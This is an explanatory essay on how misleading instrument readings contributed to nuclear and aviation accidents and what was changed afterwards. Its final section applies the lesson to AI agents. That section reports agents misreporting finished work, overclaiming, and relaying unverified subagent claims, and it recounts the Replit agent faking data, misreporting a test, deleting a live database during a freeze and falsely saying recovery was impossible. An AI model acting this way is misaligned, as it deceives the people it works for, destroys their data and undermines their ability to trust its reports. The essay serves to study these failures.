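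An operator must also know how the readings should behave together, and in the 1970s the nuclear industry misunderstood this for leaks at the top of the pressurizer. According to Derivan, the emergency injection at the Westinghouse reactor at Beznau, Switzerland, was designed to start only when pressure and level were both low. When a relief valve stuck open there in 1974, the pressure fell but the level rose, so the injection did not start. The designers had assumed that a leak would lower both, and the same assumption later misled the operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

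Babcock & Wilcox had a chance to correct that assumption after the Davis-Besse event. On 1 November 1977 an engineer named Kelly wrote a memo suggesting guidelines on when operators could stop the injection. His colleague Walters replied nine days later that the crew had acted correctly given their training. Like the training department, Walters assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, and Kelly had not pointed out in his memo that they had moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse. The people who wrote the training still did not understand the relationship that Derivan had worked out in the control room.

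Making such connections takes time, and emergencies often leave little of it. Derivan compares thinking under pressure to a conversation with himself, and says he could hold only one at a time. The BEA cites research suggesting that people under a heavy workload favour what they see over what they hear when the two conflict, which may be one reason crews dismissed the stall warning. The crew at Davis-Besse had 20 minutes and could have taken longer. On Air France 447, the continuous stall warning began only 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

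A fresh observer can see evidence that a busy crew has explained away. At Three Mile Island, by one of Frederick's two accounts, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the block valve. But simply adding a second person may achieve little. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 pairs of students made as many errors as 48 students working alone, even though both members of each pair were responsible for watching the displays. Neither an instruction to verify the aid's advice nor the word "Verify" on the screen made a significant difference. Students taught about the two kinds of error in advance followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

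The members of each pair had started together, with the same aid and the same displays. Someone who arrives later has no earlier explanation to defend, but also has to catch up. George Kunder at Three Mile Island and the captain of Air France 447 arrived after the trouble had begun, and both were as puzzled as the crews they joined.

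## How reactors and airliners were given indications that could be trusted

After the accidents, engineers changed what the instruments measured and what the computers did with the readings. Regulators could require such changes, but they could not ensure that every crew had a quiet moment to think or a supervisor who stood back from the panels. Investigators such as the BEA could only recommend changes, and manufacturers and operators could make them voluntarily or delay them. Some of the new instruments reached control rooms within three years, but others are still missing from most aircraft of the type that crashed in 2009.

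### A sensor on the far side of the fault

To improve on the light at Three Mile Island, a plant needed a signal from the valve or from the steam leaving it. In its action plan after the accident, the NRC called for every operating plant, and every applicant for an operating licence, to show the position of its relief and safety valves in the control room. It set out the details in NUREG-0737 (item II.D.3) in November 1980. A plant could use either a device that detected the valve's position or a reliable indication of flow in the discharge pipe.

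One solution is a switch or position sensor on the valve's stem, the rod that moves with the disc. *Acoustic monitoring of BWR main steam safety relief valves* describes boiling-water reactors that had these, along with temperature sensors on the exhaust pipes. But a valve operated by the steam may have no stem on the outside. According to Nuclear Engineering International, this has always made it hard to determine such a valve's position completely reliably.

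An acoustic sensor avoids the problem, because steam makes a lot of noise as it passes through a valve. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, published tests of the idea in February 1980 in *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position*. Engineers fitted sensors to six common types of safety and relief valve, operated the valves under simulated plant conditions, and measured the background noise at working reactors. The signal from an open valve was 100 to 1,000 times as strong as the signal from a closed one, depending on the type of valve. An alarm set at ten times the closed-valve level would therefore have at least a tenfold margin on either side.

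Noise is still indirect evidence of a valve's position, but it comes from steam flowing through the valve. If the valve sticks open after the current to the solenoid stops, the steam keeps flowing and the sensor keeps showing an open valve.

The sensor itself can fail, and a slight leak may produce a signal between open and closed. Operating rules that one plant filed with the NRC in November 1981 made the acoustic monitor the primary instrument and a thermocouple, a temperature sensor, the backup. If both failed on one valve, the plant could run for up to seven days provided that the acoustic monitor on an adjacent valve was working. After that it had 24 hours to reach cold shutdown. The rule suggests that the noise of an open valve carried to the next one. That helps when a sensor fails, but it also means that operators may not be able to tell from an alarm which valve is open.

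Another plant's list of required instruments, also in the NRC's records, included an acoustic monitor for each relief valve and kept an indication of solenoid power. The old light is useful alongside the monitor because, when the light is dark, a quiet pipe means that the valve has closed and a noisy pipe means that it has not closed as commanded.

### Pressure and temperature as one number

The operators at Three Mile Island also needed to know whether the reactor's water was close to boiling, because a better valve indicator would not have revealed a leak elsewhere in the loop. The *subcooling margin*, the boiling point at the current pressure minus the water's actual temperature, gives this as one number. The table shows the margin during the accident, using approximate boiling points from standard steam tables.

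| Time into the accident | Pressure | Boiling point | Water temperature | Subcooling margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 2,147 psi | 647 °F | 611 °F | 36 °F |
| 2 minutes | 1,600 psi | 606 °F | 584 °F (assumed) | 22 °F |
| 6 minutes | 1,350 psi | 584 °F | 584 °F | 0 °F |

In six minutes, the falling pressure lowered the boiling point by 63 °F while the water cooled by only 27 °F, so the margin between them fell to zero. The temperature at two minutes is assumed from the President's Commission's finding that it stayed constant once injection had begun. If that assumption is right, the margin was below 22 °F and shrinking when Frederick cut the injection. The NRC's rule of that April required a margin of at least 50 °F, so it would have kept his pumps running.

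The subcooling margin is how far the coolant is below its boiling point. Unlike the pressurizer level, it distinguishes an overfull loop from a boiling one. But once the water boils, the margin stays at zero whether the loop has lost a tenth of its water or most of it. The location of the temperature sensor also matters, because a sensor in a coolant pipe is a poor guide to the core's temperature after the pumps have stopped.

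In NUREG-0737 the NRC therefore asked for an "unambiguous, easy-to-interpret" indication of inadequate core cooling. It had to work whatever had caused the poor cooling, give advance warning, and cover everything from normal operation to a completely uncovered core, without being triggered by unrelated events. Pressurized-water reactors needed thermocouples where the water leaves the core, with a range of at least 200 to 1,800 °F. At 1,350 psi, water boils at 584 °F, so a reading of 900 °F could only come from steam that had passed over uncovered fuel.

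Plants also had to evaluate ways to measure the water level in the reactor vessel itself, which TMI-2 had been unable to do. The NRC suggested combining a level instrument with a different kind of instrument, such as the thermocouples, so that the weaknesses of one method would not mislead the operators. It had first wanted the new instruments by January 1981, then called that date unrealistic and allowed another year. Its staff could not yet accept any proposed method because all were still being developed.

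By January 1982, operating plants were also to have continuous control-room displays of the pressure and water level in the containment building. Frederick had learned from a telephone call that the sump was flooding. The NRC wanted plants to study how operators would use the new core-cooling displays and alarms, including which other alarms would be sounding at the time, before choosing and placing them.

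More instruments could also have made the crowding worse. The NRC asked plants to install a safety parameter display system, a screen that gathers the most important readings in one place, and told them not to let other improvements delay it. In 1989, ten years after the accident, the NRC informed the industry that its staff had checked these displays at 57 reactor units and found that a large percentage did not meet the requirements.

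### New probes, and a speed that does not depend on them

After Air France 447, airlines could fit probes that coped better with ice or add a source of airspeed that ice in the probes could not affect. New probes came first. According to the BEA, Air France had begun replacing its older Thales probes with a newer Thales model on 27 April 2009, five weeks before the accident, and finished on its A330s and A340s by 11 June. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which in March had seen no need to require a replacement, then banned the older model from both types and allowed no more than one of the newer Thales probes on each aircraft. In August, Air France fitted probes from another maker, Goodrich, in two of the three positions.

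EASA's directive would have let Air France keep a mix of two makes of probe, but by February 2010 the airline had put Goodrich probes in the third position as well. That makes sense if the Goodrich probe resists ice better, but it left each aircraft with three identical probes again. Both makes also work on the same principle, so a dense enough cloud could still block all of them.

EASA also had to change the tests. In 2009 the BEA recommended studying what high clouds contain and then setting new certification criteria. EASA updated its technical standard for probes that October, and in March 2011 it proposed rules that would require probes to work normally in ice crystals. Until those rules were final, it imposed similar conditions on each new type of aircraft.

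The agency's test pilots tried multiple blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed its old rating of the failure's severity as "major". The BEA held that the accident had not borne out the rating's assumptions about crew behaviour. The BEA's position is more convincing, because test pilots in a simulator session about blocked probes expect the failure, unlike the Air France crew.

An airspeed indication that did not rely on pressure probes already existed in 2009. Barthe (2007), in Airbus's safety magazine, describes the Back-Up Speed Scale, which was standard on the A380 and optional on the A330. It used the angle of attack, so false pressures did not affect it. The scale showed coloured bands instead of numbers, and the pilot kept the speed in the green band. Jean-Michel Roy, an Airbus vice-president, told FlightGlobal that the company had developed such a mode after cases in which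 A330s and A340s could not isolate the wrong airspeed. But the scale worked only below 25,000 feet, so it could not have helped the crew of Air France 447 when the aircraft's probes iced up at 35,000 feet.

Airbus has since developed a digital backup speed that works at all altitudes. It relies on the standard relation for the lift of a wing:

load factor × weight = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

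The load factor is lift divided by weight, which is 1 in steady level flight, and motion sensors can measure it. The lift coefficient depends mainly on the angle of attack. A computer that knows the weight, the load factor and the angle of attack can therefore calculate the speed. The calculation takes a square root, so a 10 per cent error in the lift coefficient makes the speed wrong by only about 5 per cent, or 14 knots at 272 knots.

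Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* gives the accuracy of the backup speed as plus or minus 15 knots. The display puts a line through the last digit so that pilots do not read it too precisely. This accuracy is crude for normal flying but ample for spotting a blocked probe, which in the BEA's example cut the indicated speed from 272 knots to 97. The computers also use the backup speed to check the ordinary ones, and the warning screen shows the status of all four speeds and when to switch to the backup. Most ice blockages are brief, so the crew can switch back afterwards.

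Few A330s have the digital backup speed. Airbus (2023) wrote that the latest enhancements had reached all members of its computer-controlled family since 2020. However, Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) shows the function on 31 per cent of the A320 family and 11 per cent of A330s, and still in development for the A380. The upgrade is a software change that usually takes less than five hours, and Airbus has offered the software free for compatible aircraft. Some aircraft lack the necessary hardware, and Airbus urges airlines with mixed fleets not to delay upgrading for that reason, which suggests that some have. The function comes into use more than once a day across the aircraft that have it.

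In January 2018 EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2018) warned that if ice affected two angle-of-attack sensors at once, the older backup speed scale on the A320 family could be wrong. It required airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual, and the FAA issued a matching rule in the US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*. A vane and a Pitot probe work on different principles, but both sit in the airflow outside the aircraft, where ice can reach them. Airbus has therefore looked beyond these sensors. Its *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a system that can also derive airspeed from the engine, which is less sensitive to debris than a probe.

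### Rejecting a unit whose values keep jumping

Two of Qantas 72's three units supplied correct angles of attack, so Airbus needed only to make the computers stop using data from the bad one. Its first response was a procedure, because new software would take months. On 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident, it told A330 crews that if a fault message appeared about the inertial half of one of the Northrop Grumman units, they should switch off that unit's air data half and then its inertial half, according to the ATSB (2011). EASA made the procedure compulsory from 19 November.

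The procedure used the unit's correct message about its inertial data to detect the false angles, which triggered no message of their own. In December Airbus added a step for cases in which the "off" lights failed to come on. It revised the procedure again after the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 on 27 December, so that other systems would not use the bad data. Crews had to carry out the procedure quickly, because Qantas 72 had dived only two minutes after the first false values.

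The new software removed the need to act quickly. The computers still average the angles from sensors 1 and 2, but they no longer hold an old value for 1.2 seconds, so a false value can't be accepted at the end of the hold. They compare the three angles with one another and check whether each is steady over time. If one repeatedly jumps for brief periods, a pattern that defeated the old rules, they reject the air data unit supplying it for the rest of the flight, and that unit's angles can no longer set off false stall warnings.

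Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009. In 2011 EASA certified later versions for every A330 and A340 model except one, whose certification Airbus expected in February 2012. These versions also changed how the computers handle several other quantities from the air data units.

The ATSB concluded that passengers and crew could be confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. Airbus had also been confident about brief false values in 1992, but the new claim is better supported because the new rules no longer depend on when a false value returns. They still depend on most of the sensors being right, so ice on two of them could make the comparison fail.

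Northrop Grumman had a harder task. Nobody had found out what made the unit attach the wrong label to a value, so the company could not prevent the failure and worked on detecting it instead. The ATSB's report, published in December 2011, is inconsistent about how far this work had gone. According to the abstract, the company had already modified the unit to detect such failures better, but the summary describes the modification as still to come. An improved test would let the unit mark its own bad data as invalid, which would protect every system that receives the data, not only the flight controls. Like the original tests, though, it would find only the kind of error its designers had in mind.

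### Acting before the cause is known

Even with better instruments, the crew still has to decide what to do. Before 1979, reactor emergency procedures were generally organized by type of accident. Operators first had to work out whether they had, say, a leak or a broken steam pipe, and then turn to the procedure for it. At Three Mile Island, the operators did not think they had a leak, so the procedure for leaks did not help them.

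The industry's solution was the symptom-based procedure, which starts from what the operators can observe. If the subcooling margin is too small, they inject water, whether the cause is a stuck valve, a broken pipe or something no analyst has thought of. They can look for the cause later. The NRC's bulletin of April 1979 already took this approach, basing the use of the injection pumps on pressure, temperature and time.

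It is hard to measure how much such procedures reduce mistakes. When the NRC estimated the value of one later improvement to operating procedures, it assumed that operators would make 7 per cent fewer errors, so that figure is not evidence that the procedures worked. The case for symptom-based procedures rests mainly on the accident itself, in which applying a simple rule to two correct readings would have kept the core covered.

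Pilots already had a similar procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to fly at known pitch and thrust settings. It required less diagnosis than the old reactor procedures but still required some, and none of the 13 crews the BEA studied had followed it.

The BEA thought this weakness went well beyond one procedure. Whenever designers rely on a crew to act, it wrote, they suppose that the crew can first control the aircraft and then quickly find the right entry in the "dictionary of procedures". Surprise can remove both abilities at once, so two safeguards that look separate can fail together. On Air France 447, the pilots' failure to control the flight path made the situation harder to understand, and they never reached the procedure that would have steadied the aircraft.

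Training was the quickest thing to change. In the summer of 2009 Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session in which they flew at high altitude without stall protection, approached a stall with the warning sounding, and landed without airspeed readings. That September Airbus recommended that all its customers practise the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The BEA later recommended that EASA require regular practice of stall recovery, including at high altitude, and build surprise into simulator exercises. Practice helps most when it resembles the real event, and the Air France crew's simulator exercise had not resembled theirs.

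In December 2010, EASA added a rule that crews had to wait until the indicated speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds before switching the autopilot back on, in case two blocked probes gave the same wrong speed. Like the other procedures, the rule worked only if a busy crew remembered it.

Newer Airbus software leaves the crew less to do when airspeed data fail. The autopilot used to need two consistent airspeeds, but after the upgrade it can keep flying with one, or with only the backup speed. If there are no air data at all and the flaps are retracted, it can hold the aircraft level on its heading while the automatic thrust keeps the speed near the middle of the safe range. According to Airbus, 25 per cent of A330s have its package of autopilot improvements, which also covers failures in other systems.

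Another upgrade limits how far the pilot can raise the nose in alternate law, when the normal stall protection is lost. It would have acted directly on the Air France pilot's sustained pull. The limit depends on pitch angle, which motion sensors measure, and on altitude, which ice in the probes distorts only slightly, so it works without a valid airspeed and even if the pilot doesn't understand what is happening. Airbus says only that it delays a possible stall, since an aircraft that is slow enough can stall with its nose at a modest angle. In February 2026, a fifth of the A320 family and 0 per cent of A330s had this protection.

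### What became of the BEA's recommendations

The BEA made 41 recommendations, many about search and rescue, flight recorders and air traffic control. The table tracks the ones on what pilots could see or hear about the aircraft's speed and the stall.

| Subject | BEA's recommendation | Regulatory change in the BEA's July 2012 list | Change by Airbus or Air France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes in ice crystals | Study high clouds and revise the tests (2009) | Ban on the older Thales probe, and proposed icing rules | New probes on all Air France A330s and A340s by February 2010 |
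| Angle-of-attack display | Consider whether to require one (2011) | None | Backup speed calculated from the angle |
| Warning that names the airspeed fault | Study its value (2012) | None | Status of every speed source on the warning screen |
| Visual sign of a stall | Decide when to require one (2012) | None | Red "STALL" message on the main display |
| Stall warning below 60 knots | Review the rule (2012) | None | None in the 2026 brochure |

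The last three recommendations were new in the final report, so regulators had not had time to act on them. But in 2026 Airbus still described its upgrades as going beyond what regulators require, and the only item marked mandatory in its brochure concerns runway overruns. Airbus therefore chose to add the backup speed and the red message, and airlines that operate older A330s can decline them.

The BEA argued that only a direct reading of the angle of attack would let a crew recognise a stall quickly. That seems too strong, since the TAM crew of 2003 recovered by obeying the audible warning. Still, the Air France pilots were in a stall that neither the pitch nor the speed display revealed, and a gauge reading more than 40 degrees would have been hard to dismiss. Airbus's backup speed indication also uses the angle-of-attack sensors, but it converts the angle into a speed, which is a less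 direct sign of a deep stall.

The 60-knot rule is hard to change because keeping the warning on at low measured speeds would bring back the risk of false alarms that the rule exists to prevent. FlightGlobal reported that the BEA's recommendation concerned how the warning works at extreme angles of attack. If the computers trigger the red message from the same angle-of-attack readings as the sound, it will also disappear when the measured speeds fall below 60 knots.

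### The water gauge at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the core of its Unit 1 reactor lost cooling and melted. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, Unit 1's crew had instruments to measure the water level in the reactor vessel. One of them regained power that evening and at 9:30 p.m. showed water 0.45 metres above the top of the fuel. According to *Evaluation of plant status by the fuel range water level indicators*, by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, the real level was probably below the bottom of the fuel, at least 3.45 metres lower.

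The gauge measured the reactor's water level by comparing the pressures at the bottom of two water-filled pipes. One, the reference leg, was meant to stay full so that its pressure stayed constant. The other was open to the reactor near the bottom of the vessel, so its pressure rose and fell with the water level. A small difference meant a high level. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, gives the range of the Unit 1 gauge as 78.53 kilopascals (kPa) at 3 metres below the top of the fuel and 1.06 kPa at 5 metres above it. Each metre of water therefore changed the difference by about 9.7 kPa.

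Losing a metre of water from the reference leg had the same effect on the gauge as gaining a metre in the reactor. If 3.45 metres of water boiled away from the reference leg, the pressure difference would shrink by about 33 kPa and the reading would rise from the bottom of the fuel to 0.45 metres above the top. TEPCO thinks roughly this happened after the overheated core damaged seals or tubes, hot gas leaked into the containment vessel, and the heat boiled the water in the reference leg. *Analyzing reactor water level measurements in the Fukushima Daiichi 1 accident* supports this explanation with a separate computer model, which reproduced the gauge's behaviour by assuming a small leak of superheated steam within six and a half hours of the earthquake.

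Later readings fit the explanation well. The reference leg could lose at most about 7.0 metres of water inside the containment vessel, and the other pipe joined the reactor about 5.5 metres below the top of the fuel. With that water gone and the reactor's water level below the connection, the gauge should have shown −5.5 + 7.0 = 1.5 metres above the top of the fuel. It showed 1.3 metres from half past midnight until about 6:30 a.m. The other pipe could lose about 3.3 metres of water, which would lower the reading to −1.8 metres. TEPCO records that the reading fell to −1.7 metres by about noon and stayed there, by which time the gauge was measuring little except the water left in its own pipes.

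Unit 1 is a hard case for the remedies from the earlier accidents, because its water-level gauge already met the first one. The reading did not rely on a command, and it followed the water level in normal operation. The gauge failed in the emergency it was supposed to reveal, because heat from the uncovered core emptied the reference leg and made it read high.

A second gauge of the same kind, channel B, did not help. At 1:55 a.m. it showed water 0.53 metres above the fuel, about 0.8 metres lower than channel A showed. TEPCO suggests that channel B may have read lower because its pipe was about 3 metres longer inside the containment vessel and so had more water to lose. The difference might have made an operator doubt the exact level, but both channels showed the fuel covered.

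Instruments that measured something other than water level were more likely to stay accurate. The reactor pressure gauge shared the reference leg, but the same fault hardly affected it. The water in the leg added only about 90 kPa, roughly 1 per cent of the reactor's normal operating pressure, so even an empty leg would have caused only a small error. But operators could not work out the water level from pressure alone. Thermocouples at the core might have shown that it was too hot for the fuel to be covered, and in 1980 the NRC had recommended using them alongside level gauges in case a gauge misled operators. However, boiling-water reactors like Unit 1 differ from the Three Mile Island type. After an industry study found that thermocouples inside boiling-water cores would be of very limited use, the NRC dropped its requirement for them in December 1982. The American rule did not bind TEPCO,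 but its history shows that experts had considered thermocouples and doubted their value in reactors like Unit 1.

Comparing the reading with the water supply would also have raised suspicion, because the reading rose by 0.85 metres between 9:30 p.m. and 12:30 a.m. while nobody was putting water into the reactor. Like the high level and low pressure at Three Mile Island, this combination could not occur in a closed, cooling reactor.

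A symptom-based procedure would have worked less well here than in 1979. Such a procedure lets operators act without diagnosing the accident, but it depends on a true symptom, and "water above the fuel" was false. Better handling of bad data would not have been enough either, because the gauge's electronics were correctly converting a real pressure difference, so a self-test of the circuits would have found nothing wrong.

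The Investigation Committee concluded that treating false readings as correct would misrepresent the accident, but discarding them would waste some of the few clues available. An engineer who knows what makes a gauge read falsely can work backwards from the error to the conditions that caused it. TEPCO did this with the impossible water levels, using them to estimate when hot gas had begun to leak from the reactor.

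Engineers have since proposed two kinds of repair. *Development of Water Level Gage Drift Recovery System* puts Unit 1's gauge error at more than 4 metres and proposes refilling the reference leg with water from outside. This would correct the existing gauge if operators had enough water and pressure to spare and the leg did not boil dry again. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) built a level sensor that needs no reference leg. It combines a heater with a thermocouple. Water carries heat away faster than steam does, so the thermocouple gets hotter when the water drops below it. In a demonstration, the sensor ran on a small battery through 100 metres of cable, so people could read it from a safe distance without the plant's power.

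## When an AI system's error reaches the evidence used to find it

The water gauge at Fukushima Unit 1 failed because the overheated core boiled away the water the gauge needed. An AI agent's report can fail in a similar way when the misunderstanding that spoils the agent's work also spoils its account of that work. This is AI-corrupted diagnosis. Some of the best-known AI failures are not examples of it because they left the evidence intact.

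### Reports of finished work

At Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. An agent's final message likewise shows only that the agent has stopped and treats the job as done, but people easily read it as proof that the job is done. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents as they build on their own earlier code, classified 2,157 final reports. In 52 per cent of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. It gave the same kind of clean report in 73 per cent of the steps that passed.

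A clean report is therefore only 73 ÷ 52 = 1.4 times as likely after a success as after a failure. If half of all steps succeed, a clean report raises the probability of success from 50 to 58 per cent. The same ratio was 1 for the light at Three Mile Island, which means it gave no information, and 100 for the imaginary position sensor that missed one stuck valve in a hundred. Failed sessions lasted about as long as successful ones, so the time an agent takes gives no warning of failure.

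The agents typically stopped once the program passed the tests they had been given or had written themselves. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 was building software that lays out web pages. The program passed every test the agent could see but gave the wrong size to "floats", the boxes that text flows around. Only two of the visible tests covered float layout, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. An agent that writes its own tests can do worse, because if it misreads the instructions, tests based on that misreading will pass a program that makes the same mistake. The A330's flight control software had a similar weakness, because two separate teams wrote it from the same specification.

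Sometimes the agent itself receives a false indication. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered websites while agents were using them. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item to Amazon, and the researchers forged a reply with the standard web code for success. The code was only a proxy indication that the return had gone through, but the agent declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

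Across the altered tasks, four of the six agents that read pages as text declared completion in 99 to 100 per cent of their runs, and 54 to 85 per cent of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65 per cent of runs, but more than half of those had also failed. The researchers designed these tasks to be difficult, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary browsing. But they show that an agent that declares completion less often is not necessarily more accurate when it does.

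According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent may complete a task and still misdescribe what it observed, what its files contain or why its solution works. Checking that the task was completed would not reveal such an error, which could mislead whoever has to repair the program later.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions from real use, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions, so it does not measure how often users receive a false report. According to the same paper, Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (agents it has put to work) without verifying them. An agent that had no part in the original mistake can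 therefore give the user a false report.

The problem is not common in every test. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small programming jobs that each offered a shortcut which looked like a finished solution. In 12 runs each, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. However, a configuration that did so 22 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of never doing so in 12 runs. The jobs were also small, whereas the failures in *Multi-step SWE* came from long projects where an honest misunderstanding has more room to grow.

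### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which wrote code from his descriptions in ordinary language. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) recounts what happened, drawing on his public posts.

On 17 July Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that Replit's agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test, an automatic check of one small part of a program. According to Gizmodo, the agent had created a fake algorithm that made the application appear to work. Lemkin later described a database of 4,000 fictional people.

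Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then deleted Lemkin's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything. When he questioned it, the agent admitted running a database command without permission. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes a screenshot in which the agent said it "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty".

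This explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an earlier action even if that reason played no part in it, and "panicked" is the word a human programmer might use in an apology. If the database did appear empty to the agent, a false or misread indication preceded the deletion, but the message alone is not enough to establish that the database appeared empty.

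Lemkin also needed to know whether he could get the data back. The agent told him that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not work on databases, that all earlier versions were gone, and that there were no automatic backups. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and restoring one took a single click, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

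The deletion caused the alarm, but it was easier to find than the other errors. The fake data and the misreported test fit the definition of AI-corrupted diagnosis much more clearly, because they made the application look sound to someone checking it. The false statement about recovery also fits the definition. If Lemkin had believed that statement, he would have given up on data that was still there, much as the operators at Three Mile Island left the block valve open because they thought the relief valve was shut.

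Most of these details come from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. Masad confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable, but his statement does not confirm Lemkin's account of the fake reports. Later summaries are not always reliable. For example, OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists "permanent data loss" among the consequences.

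### Different models, the same mistake

Asking another model to check an unreliable agent's work helps only if the second model does not make the same mistake. Backups of the same design can fail together, as three probes did when they iced up on Air France 447. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models are wrong in the same way.

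The researchers used answers that models had already given to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Leaving out questions that either model got right prevents two good models from looking similar merely because both are often right.

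| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Two models from Google and Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Buying a second model from another supplier may therefore add much less diversity than the buyer expects.

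The study also covers the case in which one model marks another's answers. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, and the judge would get 40 of the same questions wrong. If they gave the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of those 40, which is the Helm average, the judge would mark 24 wrong answers as right. It would mark about 13 as right if it picked its own wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

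However, people who had never met would also agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This might also explain part of the link with accuracy. As models improve, they stop missing the easy questions, and the ones they still miss may have a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. The shared cause can lie in the questions as well as in the models, just as the Air France probes had the same design and flew through the same cloud. In either case, a second model is less useful for catching the first one's errors.

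More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors: models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

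Correlation also limits the value of averaging. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. If three forecasters have errors of equal typical size and a correlation of r between each pair, averaging them leaves this share of the error variance:

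(1 + 2r) ÷ 3

At r = 0.77, averaging three forecasts leaves 85 per cent of the mean squared error, which makes the typical error only 8 per cent smaller. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among people. At r = 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would make the typical error 32 per cent smaller. The comparison probably makes people's errors look somewhat more independent than they are, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026. But the difference is large enough that nobody should be as reassured by three similar forecasts as by three independent ones.

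### Wrong diagnoses in the right format

On Qantas Flight 72, a false angle-of-attack reading had the same validity flag as a true one. An AI system that diagnoses faults can present a similar problem. Companies increasingly want AI to do root-cause analysis on their software, which means tracing a failure's symptoms back to its cause. The usual test is OpenRCA. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), it contains 335 real failure cases with 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements, and the best model initially solved about 11 per cent of the cases.

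Gopal and Krishnan (2026) report more recent scores in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* A system receives 30 minutes of data and has to name some combination of the component that failed, the kind of fault and the time it began (to within a minute). A case counts as solved only if every requested item is right. The table gives the percentage of cases solved, with GPT-5.2 as the model throughout. The "Market" dataset comes from two separate installations of the same software.

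| System | Market 1 | Market 2 | Bank | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA's own agent | 11.4 | 16.7 | 27.9 | 29.4 |
| Gopal and Krishnan's system | 17.1 | 14.1 | 27.9 | 35.3 |
| The same, with handwritten rules about faults | 25.7 | 24.4 | 36.8 | 56.9 |
| The same, with rules an AI drew from Market 1 failures | Not tested | 35.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| The same AI-made rules, without the fixed procedure | Not tested | 42.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

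The handwritten rules' scores are inflated in three of the columns because the researchers wrote the rules after inspecting cases from the same datasets. GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the paper appeared in July 2026, so current systems may well score higher. But better models may not remove every weakness. Gopal and Krishnan cite a study by Taeyoon Kim and colleagues in which five models ran the whole test and the main types of failure persisted in the stronger models.

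Missing data explains few of the failures. In 69 of the 70 cases from Market 1, the faulty component had at least one abnormal measurement in the data the researchers extracted. As with the pressure and temperature readings at Three Mile Island, the information was usually there but hard to interpret. Gopal and Krishnan observed that OpenRCA's own agent often left some files unexamined and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Antkiewicz and Czarnecki, 2026) tested six models on two sets of real cases and sorted the mistakes into 16 common reasoning failures.

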